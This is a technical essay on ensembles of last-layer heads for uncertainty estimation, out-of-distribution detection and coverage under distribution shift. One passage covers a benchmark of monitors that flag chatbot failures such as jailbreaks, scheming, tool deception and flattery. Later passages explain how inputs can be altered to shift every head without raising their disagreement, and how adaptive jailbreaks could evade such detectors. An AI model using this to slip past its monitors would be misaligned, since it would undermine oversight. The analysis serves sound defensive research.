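Neural Bootstrapper imitates a bootstrap ensemble with one network. It divides the training examples into blocks, one for each feature in the last hidden layer. If there are 512 features, it draws 512 positive random weights that average one in each epoch. The seventh weight, for example, multiplies both the loss of every example in block 7 and the value of feature 7 before the features reach the head. The network learns to associate each rescaling of its features with the corresponding reweighting of its training data.

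To make a prediction, the method computes the features of the new input once, multiplies them by many newly drawn random weight vectors, and applies the same head each time. The spread of the outputs is used in place of the spread of a bootstrap ensemble. Making 100 predictions for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.9 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for dropout, which repeated the full pass through the network. The random weights are present throughout training, so they also affect the features. The method therefore isn't an ensemble on frozen features, although it too computes the features only once per input.

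Shin and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect images of house numbers from SVHN, a very different data set. Neural Bootstrapper reached an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.939 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.919 and 0.923 for two versions of a deep ensemble, and 0.899 for softmax confidence. With small adjustments to each input that make the two data sets easier to separate, Neural Bootstrapper and the Mahalanobis distance both reached 0.991. Shin and colleagues gave no error bars for this test.

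The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about disagreement because the final score came from a logistic regression trained to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Its four inputs were the highest average class probability, the standard deviation of the raw class scores, the entropy of the average prediction, and the average entropy of the separate predictions. The last two determine the mutual information, which measures disagreement, so the regression could have relied on disagreement, but it could also have relied on plain confidence. Training on examples of house numbers also gave it an advantage that a detector in use usually lacks.

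Shin and colleagues also ran a separate experiment on simulated regression curves, which tested coverage rather than detection. The 95% bands contained the true curve almost 95% of the time, about as often as the bands from an ordinary bootstrap of 1,000 networks.

### Making heads differ without resampling

Gillis and colleagues compared several detectors on the same frozen ResNet-18, which classified CIFAR-10 images with 94% accuracy. Near inputs came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, and far inputs from MNIST, SVHN and a set of texture photographs. Each ensemble had 32 heads, trained for 40 epochs on all the training images, and used mutual information as its score.

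No head in this study was trained on a resample. The "plain" heads differed only in their random starting weights, and the other two kinds also had a penalty for similarity. The nearest-neighbour detector, which has no heads, scales all feature vectors to the same length and then measures the distance from a new vector to its 50th-closest training example.

| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR@95, near | FPR@95, far |
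|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain heads | 0.812 | 0.858 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Heads with a covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Softmax confidence, one head | 0.859 | 0.909 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 | 0.920 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The best ensemble only matched the softmax confidence of the network's original head, and on near inputs it did worse. Its AUROC there was almost identical, but its error rate at the 95% threshold was clearly higher. The plain heads had a respectable AUROC but an error rate of 90% at that threshold, which would make them useless as a detector that has to catch nearly every unfamiliar input. Nearest neighbours did best on every measure.

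Gillis and colleagues don't claim the best detection scores, but they point out that the heads need little storage and also supply class probabilities, while the nearest-neighbour method has to store and search the features of all 50,000 training images. Their error bars are small, at most 0.006 for the ensembles' AUROCs, but they come from ten restarts of the heads on a single trained network. Using another ResNet-18 might shift all the scores by more than these error bars.

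### Two penalties for similarity

The orthogonality penalty pushes the weight vectors of different heads towards right angles, where each vector contains all the weights of one head. This doesn't ensure that the heads' predictions differ. For example, if two features were identical for every training photograph, one head could use only the first and another only the second. Their weight vectors would be at right angles, but the heads would agree on all of these photographs. They could still disagree about an aeroplane that activates just one of the two features, which may be why this penalty helped at all.

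The covariance penalty acts on what the heads compute. Each head first turns the features into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then turns the embedding into class scores. If Z is a table with one row for each of N images, containing the centred embeddings of all K heads side by side, and each embedding has D numbers, the penalty is

(1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The penalty is zero when every number has a variance of one and no two numbers are correlated, whether they belong to the same head or different heads. In the example with two identical features, copying the same information into two heads would produce correlated embeddings and a large penalty.

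The extra layer alone doesn't explain the improvement. Without the penalty, heads with an embedding had an AUROC of 0.725 on near inputs and 0.758 on far ones, well below the plain heads. On MNIST, applying the orthogonality penalty to the embedding weights changed almost nothing because the next layer could undo its effect, while the covariance penalty raised the AUROC for near inputs from 0.888 to 0.944.

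More disagreement between the heads does not always improve detection. With the ResNet-18, detection was best when the penalty had a weight of about 0.5. At a weight of 4, the heads disagreed even more, but the AUROC fell to 0.765 on near inputs and 0.833 on far ones. Finding the best weight this way requires unfamiliar test images. Gillis and colleagues reduce this concern by showing that a separate search on MNIST led to the same value.

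Adding more heads made little difference. On MNIST, the AUROC of plain heads on near inputs stayed between 0.923 and 0.926 for ensembles of 4 to 128 heads.

### The comparison with a deep ensemble

Gillis and colleagues also tested how closely heads on one network can approximate a deep ensemble. Each ensemble had ten members. They trained small networks on half the CIFAR-10 classes, reaching about 81% accuracy, and used the other half as near out-of-distribution inputs and SVHN as far ones.

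The experiments measured prediction variance and expected calibration error on familiar images. Prediction variance is the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes. To calculate expected calibration error, predictions are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers are averaged. For example, a group with 90% average confidence and 80% correct answers has a gap of 0.10.

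| Detector | Prediction variance (thousandths) | Calibration error | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with a covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The square roots of these variances give the typical difference between a member's class probability and the ensemble's average, which was 0.7 percentage points with orthogonal heads, 10 with covariance heads and 15 with a deep ensemble. The covariance penalty thus achieved much of a deep ensemble's diversity with one pass through the network. It also achieved about half of the deep ensemble's improvement in calibration over the orthogonal heads.

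The covariance penalty did not restore detection. The covariance heads had over 100 times the variance of the orthogonal heads, but a lower AUROC on both near and far inputs. The variance in the table was measured on familiar images, where a detector needs the heads to agree. The penalty improves detection only if it increases disagreement about unfamiliar images, such as aeroplanes, more than about familiar cats and dogs. Gillis and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak features of these small networks, since the same penalty improved detection on the ResNet-18.

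The deep ensemble was the best detector of near inputs, but on far inputs its mutual information did worse than the softmax confidence of a single network. On MNIST it had the highest AUROC on near inputs, 0.937, against 0.931 for both kinds of heads, although the covariance heads had twice its prediction variance. Higher variance on familiar images therefore does not reliably indicate which ensemble will detect more unfamiliar inputs.

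### What this implies for bootstrap heads

We can't assume that the figure of 0.812 for plain heads also holds for bootstrap heads. Gillis and colleagues attribute the similarity of heads to the gradients they share through the network, but a frozen network receives no gradients. On frozen features, the heads are more likely to be similar because the loss is convex. Convexity would not make bootstrap heads identical, because each one trains on different data.

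Two studies allow a rough comparison of resampling with random starts, because Brosse et al. and Gillis et al. both trained networks on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the other five. The spread of bootstrap heads had an AUROC of 0.777 in the first study. In the second, which used a stronger network than the small ones above, plain heads reached 0.746 and orthogonal heads 0.771. The networks and the measures of disagreement differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the methods, but they give no reason to think that resampling is much worse than random starts.

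On the ResNet-18, a version of the Mahalanobis distance measured from class averages did well on far inputs and poorly on near ones. Bootstrap heads might show a similar pattern because least-squares heads are linked to the Mahalanobis distance, though the link is looser for classification heads.

In the ResNet-18 comparison, softmax confidence scores 0.859 and 0.909 without extra heads, and nearest neighbours scores 0.887 and 0.934. A bootstrap ensemble on the same features would have to beat softmax confidence to justify its extra heads, and nearest neighbours to be the best detector. None of the results from Brosse and colleagues suggest a gain large enough to beat nearest neighbours.

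Resampling changes the training data and the covariance penalty changes the loss, so the two can also be combined, though Gillis and colleagues did not do so.

### From images to language

Gillis and colleagues repeated part of their study on text. They froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained 32 heads to sort messages from five online discussion groups. The near inputs were messages from five related groups, and the far inputs were messages with their words shuffled. The orthogonality penalty raised the AUROC on far inputs from 0.825 to 0.881. The covariance penalty did not improve it further, and it lowered the AUROC on near inputs from 0.773 to 0.752. Disagreement between heads on frozen language features can therefore detect unfamiliar text, at least when its words are shuffled.

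Monitoring a chatbot for bad behaviour is harder, because an unfamiliar failure may look like ordinary conversation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem called MOOD. Commercial guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, are trained on examples of most known failures, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven types of failure.

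The seven types were jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), two forms of deception about using software tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user. A language model checked samples of the training data for each type. It found matches in 7.8% of conversations for attempts to control the user and in at most 4% for each of the other six types. Feng and colleagues attributed most of the matches to errors by the checker.

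Each detector used a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The main measure is recall, the share of unsafe conversations a detector flags. The table shows results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Feng and colleagues' averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which every detector in the table had a recall of about 91%. The second column leaves that set out of the average.

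| Detector | Reported average recall | Average recall on the seven unseen types | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 37.1% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

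The ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one. With another language model, Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble did slightly better, with an average recall of 33.5% against 32.0% for a single model. Feng and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the strong correlation between the five outputs. These were whole guard models, which suggests that separate weights in every layer don't ensure useful disagreement.

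The ensemble's score in this test was the highest of its five members' scores, so the test doesn't measure disagreement alone. The score is high whether only one guard model or all five rate a conversation as unsafe, and it is low if all five give a low score to a new kind of deception. The variance or mutual information of the five outputs might have ranked the conversations differently.

Perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance added more, together raising the reported recall from about 39% to about 45%. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and Feng and colleagues computed it with a model they had trained on safe conversations. For the Mahalanobis distance, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's last-layer features on safe conversations. They then added each score to the guard's own, with the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations,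 so they needed no examples of the unseen failures.

With both additions, recall rose from 46% to 70% on jailbreaks and from 37% to 51% on scheming, but it stayed below 3% on insecure code and on both forms of tool deception, where flagging conversations at random would have achieved 1%. A false statement about one failed tool call may take up a single sentence in an otherwise ordinary conversation, so averaging perplexity over the whole text hides it.

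The features mattered as much as the distance. Feng and colleagues found an average recall of 44.8% when they computed the Mahalanobis distance from the guard's own features. With features from the original language model, before guard training, recall was 39.4%, barely above the guard alone. Since the variance of linear heads is closely related to this distance, bootstrap heads on the guard's frozen features might detect more than the five guard models did. Feng and colleagues did not test such heads, and the text experiment of Gillis and colleagues did not use resampling, so neither study shows how well bootstrap heads would monitor a language model.

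The last column of the table shows that better detection came with more false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which made them unfamiliar but not harmful. The guard models flagged none of them, while the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the bell curve reduced this to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. But a developer can make this correction only after discovering which harmless inputs cause false alarms.

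## Does coverage hold when the data distribution shifts?

Translating a safe conversation into Swahili changes the input but not the correct label. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same distribution of outcomes. In a conditional shift, the distribution of outcomes for a given input changes. For example, if a platform tightened its rules, some conversations would go from safe to unsafe even though their text stayed the same.

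Under both shifts, bootstrap intervals keep their coverage of w₀ᵀφ(x), the best linear predictor for the original training distribution. But users usually care about the true outcome, which can be far from that predictor after a shift.

### What the spread of the heads leaves out

Let m_old(x) be the mean outcome at x in the training distribution, and m_new(x) the mean outcome after a shift. The error of the fitted head's prediction is then a sum of three gaps:

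m_new(x) − ŵᵀφ(x) = [m_new(x) − m_old(x)] + [m_old(x) − w₀ᵀφ(x)] + [w₀ᵀφ(x) − ŵᵀφ(x)]

The brackets are, from left to right, the change in outcomes, the misspecification (how far the best linear head is from the truth) and the sampling error. Individual outcomes also vary around their mean. Resampling the training data simulates only the sampling error. Training keeps the misspecification small on average over the training inputs but does not limit it elsewhere.

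For example, suppose the truth is y = x² with no noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is x − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 3 the line predicts 2.83, but the truth is 9. With 100 training points, the bootstrap standard deviation at x = 3 is about 0.08, and with 10,000 it is about 0.008. The extra data therefore narrow the 95% interval from roughly 2.67–2.99 to 2.82–2.85, but it remains about 6 below the true value.

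A detector based on the heads' spread would still flag x = 3, even though the interval there has no chance of containing the truth. With 10,000 points, the heads' standard deviation is 0.0007 in the middle of the training range and 0.0018 at its edges. At x = 3, it is more than four times the highest value in that range.

A conditional shift can reduce coverage without triggering the detector. In the earlier example, 400 dogs that look alike weighed 20 kg on average. Suppose a change of diet raises the average for dogs with this appearance to 23 kg. The interval for the mean, 20 ± 0.4 kg, now almost never contains the true mean, and the interval for individual dogs, 12 to 28 kg, contains about 89% of their weights instead of 95%. The heads' predictions differ no more than before, because they depend only on the photograph.

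### Classifier heads far from the data

The spread at x = 3 is large because a linear head's output keeps changing as the input moves away. A softmax head's probabilities instead saturate. If the feature vector is s times a fixed vector v, each head's raw scores grow in proportion to s, so as s grows, the head's probabilities approach 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for every other class. The average prediction then approaches the share of heads that vote for each class, and the entropy of each head's prediction approaches zero.

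Mutual information therefore approaches the entropy of the votes. If nine of ten heads vote "dog" and one votes "cat", the limit is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. If all ten heads vote "dog", the limit is zero, however strange the input is.

Moving further away doesn't increase disagreement between heads. Suppose the raw score for "dog" minus the raw score for "cat" is normally distributed across heads, with mean a and standard deviation b. The share of heads that vote "cat" depends only on a/b, which stays the same when s doubles because a and b both double. If a equals b, about 16% of heads vote "cat", and ten random heads all agree about 18% of the time. If a is three times b, they all agree about 99% of the time.

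Disagreement between the heads' predicted probabilities can even fall as inputs move farther from the training data. Two heads with score differences of 1 and 3 give "dog" probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, with a variance of 0.012. Tripling the features raises the differences to 3 and 9, and the variance drops to 0.0006. The spread of the raw scores triples, which is another reason to measure disagreement before the softmax.

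### Three theorems about distance

Theorems about ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, describe the same saturation in terms of the original input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each, every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the scores grow steadily apart. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the softmax confidence then approaches 1 for almost every starting input.

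Hein and colleagues' theorem assumes that no two classes have scores that change identically throughout a region, which they consider a very weak condition. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so they note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It applies more naturally to measurements with no fixed upper bound.

Unlike ReLU networks, radial basis function networks have features that fade to zero far from the training points, so their predictions there approach an even split between the classes. This would help a detector that flags low confidence, but not one that flags disagreement between the ensemble's heads. If the heads have no intercepts, they all approach the same even split, and the mutual information used to measure their disagreement goes to zero.

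Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the analysis to ensembles. They prove that as one input coordinate grows, such as a measurement in a patient's record, four measures approach fixed values: the maximum softmax probability, the variance across members, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information. The proof requires every logit of every member to depend on every input coordinate in the region where the input ends up. On their two-dimensional toy data, about 6% of the plotted points violated this condition for a single network. A frozen ReLU feature map followed by a head is a ReLU network, so the theorem covers last-layer ensembles under the same condition.

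The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance. It doesn't by itself establish Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that these scores can't detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, because a score can settle at a high value. A limit of 0.325 nats would stand out if familiar inputs have mutual information near zero. In their toy experiment, an ensemble with random anchors lacked the ordinary ensemble's large areas of constant uncertainty. They suggest this could be because the anchored ensemble's members were more diverse.

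A more hopeful result comes from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They keep a ReLU feature map fixed and give the weights of a two-class head a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. A standard approximation to the average prediction is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

z = μᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

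As the features grow, the numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so z levels off. The confidence far from the data is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance of the weights in the direction that the data determine best. This agrees with the voting argument. The limiting confidence is approximately the majority's share of the votes in an infinite ensemble of heads drawn from the Gaussian, so it is fixed but below 1.

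The bound can be too weak to help. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and λ is 1, it allows a confidence of 0.96. If λ is 0.01, as in the earlier example with ears and metal, the bound is indistinguishable from 1. With ten bootstrap heads on 512 features, λ is exactly zero because the heads agree in most directions, so the theorem gives no protection. A wider prior can increase λ for a Bayesian head, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Their theorem covers only two classes, and for more classes they rely on experiments.

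### A benchmark with three levels of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets to measure how quickly coverage falls as the distribution shifts. Each method produced 95% intervals for outcomes such as concrete strength or power plant output. All tuning used only data from the original distribution.

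They tested each method at three levels of distribution shift. The first was an ordinary random split. In the second, called soft shift, the test data came mostly from one end of a physical variable's range but still overlapped with the training data. In the third, called hard shift, five of the seven data sets required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from younger samples. The other two involved changed conditions, namely a jet-engine fault that was absent from training and an air-quality sensor's first winter in use.

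The table gives average coverage for seven of the methods. The last column shows the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees with a noise estimate | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
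| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (answered inputs only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

A Gaussian process predicts from an input's similarity to the training points, and its uncertainty grows as that similarity decreases. Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that never abstain. The weighted conformal method can abstain, and its hard-shift coverage comes from only four data sets because it abstained on every input in the other three.

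The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues included a deep ensemble of five whole networks with different random starts, but no ensemble of bootstrap heads. The deep ensemble's intervals combined the disagreement between networks with each network's estimate of the noise. Heads on one frozen network would lack the variation between feature maps, so there is no reason to expect better coverage from them.

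Under soft shift, coverage also failed in some subgroups, which the average did not show. The deep ensemble covered 91% of outcomes overall, but its coverage in the worst subgroup of each data set averaged 81%. For three of the data sets, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable itself, so the gap partly measures how coverage changes as inputs move away from the training data.

Under hard shift, coverage fell most where point predictions got much worse. Across 77 combinations of method and data set, the rank correlation between error growth and coverage loss was 0.74. On a yacht water-resistance data set, the median method's error grew 70-fold. The misspecification gap can produce such failures, as in the quadratic example. Average coverage for the 11 methods was 0.46 on the five extrapolation data sets and 0.81 on the two with changed conditions.

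The air-quality data show how a conditional shift can go unnoticed. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range of any single input, but the relation between the sensor's signals and the true carbon monoxide level had changed. In a refit with one random seed, the deep ensemble's monthly coverage stayed between 0.77 and 0.84 from December to March, and nothing in the data from the preceding months had indicated that this would happen.

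Better tuning on the original data didn't solve the problem either. Improvements on held-out original data had a rank correlation of 0.40 with improvements under soft shift, but only 0.04 with improvements under hard shift.

### Wrong intervals can still rank inputs

Sluijterman and colleagues warn against using confidence intervals to detect out-of-distribution inputs and suggest combining the intervals with a separate detection method. They note that such detection methods aren't designed to produce calibrated intervals.

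That observation also addresses their warning. A detector only needs to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and the quadratic example shows that intervals with very poor coverage can still do this. The benchmark gives weaker evidence for the same point. Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's coverage was 0.60, but the median rank correlation between its interval width and prediction error was still 0.65. Split conformal intervals have a constant width, so their correlation was about zero.

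This correlation, though, compares shifted inputs only with one another, and the widths include estimated noise as well as disagreement, so it doesn't measure how well disagreement separates shifted inputs from familiar ones. The reply therefore supports only the possibility of detection. Sluijterman and colleagues' warning about noise still matters in practice, because a detector will flag familiar but noisy inputs if disagreement is high wherever outcomes are noisy.

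Even if the ranking holds, multiplying all the widths by a constant may not restore coverage. Lawal and colleagues say that a factor fitted to errors from the new distribution might work for the deep ensemble, but they did not test this. In the quadratic example, multiplying the widths by about 390 makes the interval at x = 3 just reach the true value. At x = 5, the same factor gives 4.8 ± 11, which misses the true value of 25, because the error grows with the square of the distance while the heads' spread grows only roughly in proportion to it.

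### Weighting the calibration data

Conformal methods can correct for covariate shift if the new inputs overlap with the old ones. Weighted conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced, gives each calibration example a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among old inputs

and then takes a weighted quantile of the errors. The new input's own weight counts too, as if its error were infinitely large.

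In the earlier example, the line x − 1/6 approximates y = x², and a 95% conformal interval calibrated on the whole range from 0 to 1 extends about 0.14 to either side of the line. If the new inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the interval contains only 75% of the new outcomes, because the line is least accurate near the ends of the range. The density ratio is 10 between 0.9 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so weighting discards every calibration example below 0.9. The interval then widens to ±0.16, and coverage returns to 95%.

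Weighting shrinks the usable calibration sample. Of 100 calibration examples, only about 10 lie between 0.9 and 1. The new input then carries 1/11 of the total weight, or 9%. That leaves 91% for the finite errors, which is less than the required 95%, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval requires at least 19 calibration examples in that range, or about 190 overall. When the weights are unequal, a common measure of the remaining sample size is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

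Several conditions must hold. *JAWS* (2022) formally requires the new distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the old one, so it can't produce kinds of input that had no chance of appearing before. At x = 3, the old density is zero, so the ratio doesn't exist. The distribution of outcomes for a given input must also stay the same. Finally, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method requires the new distribution to be independent of the training data. This condition fails if, for example, a laboratory uses the fitted heads to choose its next experiments.

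In practice, nobody knows the density ratio exactly. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* estimates it from unlabelled new inputs and gets correct coverage in a low-dimensional example, but estimating the ratio over 512 features is much harder.

Weighting has a further drawback for a detector, because it recalibrates the method to treat the new inputs as normal. If a cat-and-dog network starts to receive many cartoons, weighting the conformal p-values by the density ratio would limit the flagged share of the new mixture to 5%. This helps if the network handles cartoons well, but it removes most of the alarms if the detector was meant to catch cartoons.

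### Bounds that weaken with distance

Some methods allow a loss of coverage but limit its size. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights fixed in advance instead of estimated density ratios, and these can favor recent examples when data drift over time. Its bound on the lost coverage depends on a weighted total-variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

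If a fixed interval rule covers 95% of outcomes under the old distribution and the total-variation distance to the new one is 0.1, the rule covers at least 85% under the new one. This bound holds for conditional shifts as well as covariate shifts. But if the two distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Users also need some outside reason to believe the distance is small, because without labels they can't measure how much the outcomes have changed.

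Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the more specific assumption that outside knowledge identifies combinations of features whose relation to the outcome is stable, and that the weights vary between populations mainly in other directions. Under this model, their confidence regions contain the weights of future populations more often than standard robust regions do. The result doesn't apply if the relation assumed to be stable also changes.

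### Calibrating with predicted labels

Siahkali and colleagues consider classifiers that receive unlabelled images from a new distribution. The proportions of the classes stay the same, but the images within each class change, for example because a camera has become noisier. Their simplest method, pseudo-calibration, treats the classifier's predictions on the new images as if they were true labels and calibrates on those. If the target is 1 − α, they prove that coverage is at least

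1 − α − L − Kρ

L is the classifier's average loss on the old data, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and barely correct predictions. K limits how fast the classifier's margin (the true class's lead over its closest rival) can change as an image changes, and ρ measures how far the images have moved on average. If the target coverage is 80%, L is 0.1 and Kρ is 0.2, the guaranteed coverage is only 50%.

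Predicted labels make the calibration errors look too small, since a classifier always ranks its own prediction first. The resulting prediction sets contain at most one label (barring ties), so their coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues' improved version replaces the predicted label with a random one when the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. They use the old labelled data to decide how uncertain the classifier must be for a label to be replaced.

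The table shows coverage for a target of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The last column uses the new images' true labels, which would not normally be available.

| Images | Calibrated on old images | Improved pseudo-calibration | Calibrated with true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest change | 30% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mildest change | 75% (4.5) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
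| MNIST, strongest change | 24% (0.4) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |

On the heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, the method almost reaches its coverage target, but a typical prediction set contains about half of the ten possible labels. On CIFAR-100, coverage exceeds the target and the sets are more than twice as large as necessary. On MNIST, coverage is far below the target. The theory guarantees that the improved version never has lower coverage than simple pseudo-calibration, but it doesn't guarantee 80% coverage.

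### Declining to answer

A method can abstain when the calibration data contain too little information about an input. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted conformal method abstained by returning an infinite interval, which it did for an average of 98% of inputs across the five extrapolation data sets. They consider abstaining the right response in these cases, but someone still has to handle those inputs, for instance by taking a new measurement or asking an engineer.

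The method also abstained often where a valid answer was possible in principle. Under soft shift, it abstained on 76% of the yacht inputs, for which the effective sample size was only 7. Better density ratios wouldn't have helped. On six data sets where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratios, the method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact ratios and 26% with estimated ones.

The method's intervals can miss the true value even when it declines to answer most shifted inputs. On the concrete data, it answered only about 3% of the hard-shift inputs, roughly eight per run, and its intervals contained the true strength for 67% of those.

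Abstaining based on the inputs also doesn't protect against a conditional shift. For the new jet-engine fault, the old and new sensor readings overlapped widely, so the method gave intervals for 63% of the inputs. These intervals contained 97% of the outcomes, but no theorem guaranteed this, because reweighting inputs can't correct a change in the outcomes that follow from them. Detecting such a change requires labelled examples from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues suggest comparing the errors on the first few examples with those seen in validation, and treating a rise as evidence that the intervals are no longer reliable.

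## Does the ensemble hold up against inputs chosen to fool it?

An attacker who can query the finished detector chooses inputs with it in mind, whereas nobody chose the new jet-engine fault or the winter air that way. The attacker's choice breaks both the exchangeability that conformal calibration relies on and the bootstrap's assumption that the input was fixed in advance.

Even a very low miss rate on random inputs gives little protection against someone who can submit many of them. Suppose a detector misses one in a thousand random aeroplane photographs. Someone who submits 1,000 of them, drawn independently, has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, and with 5,000 the chance is over 99%. Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. It limits false alarms for ordinary users, and that limit still holds when an attacker succeeds.

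For bootstrap intervals we can calculate how much the choice of input matters. Suppose the error in a head's fitted weights, ŵ − w₀, is Gaussian with covariance Σ. For a feature vector v fixed in advance, the prediction error stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time. The largest error over all feature vectors, again in standard deviations, is

max over v of |vᵀ(ŵ − w₀)| / √(vᵀΣv) = √((ŵ − w₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ŵ − w₀))

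With 512 features, this is typically about 22.6. Scheffé's method, a standard statistical correction, replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 23.8, which is large enough for the worst case. If the classical assumptions hold, the intervals then cover the best linear predictor at all inputs at once, including inputs chosen to fool the ensemble. But every interval widens by the same factor of 12, so the ranking of inputs doesn't change and the detector is no better at catching aeroplanes.

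### One change to the input moves every head

The heads all take the same φ(x) as input, so an attacker doesn't have to fool them one by one. In the pet example, the heads' variance is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) with Σ = diag(0.01, 1), as derived earlier. Suppose someone alters a photograph so that its features go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). If the average head has a weight of 2 kg on the ear feature, its prediction goes from 2 kg above the average pet to 2 kg below. The standard deviation stays the same, since √(1² × 0.01) = √((−1)² × 0.01) = 0.1. Two heads with weights of 1.9 and 2.1, for example, both reverse their predictions and still differ by 0.2.

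Although the feature vector (−1, 0) now belongs to the wrong photograph, the detector does not flag it, because it is an ordinary vector for a pet. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, since it is 1 at both points.

An attacker can hide an aeroplane in a similar way. Lowering its metal feature from 1 to 0.1 cuts the heads' standard deviation from 1 kg to 0.1 kg, the level of a typical pet. Whether a small change in the pixels can lower the feature that much depends on the feature map, and the heads add no protection.

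More generally, a change δ in the features moves the average prediction by w̄ᵀδ, while the individual heads' moves have a standard deviation of √(δᵀΣδ). The attacker wants to move the average a lot while keeping this standard deviation small. The best direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹w̄, which favours features whose weights the training data determine well. The attack is even easier with ten heads on 512 features, because the heads agree exactly in at least 503 directions. Unless the average head has no weight in any of these directions, some change moves every output by the same amount without changing the disagreement. A large enough ensemble removes these directions, but even an infinite one would have a standard deviation of 0.1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

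Tests on existing attacks don't measure how well a detector handles inputs chosen to fool it. The jailbreak set in the MOOD benchmark combines an earlier collection of jailbreaks with new ones that Feng and colleagues generated by a published method. Nobody wrote those prompts to keep the detector's score low, so the 70% recall with perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance probably overstates recall against an attacker who writes prompts to do that.

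### Optimisation without an attacker

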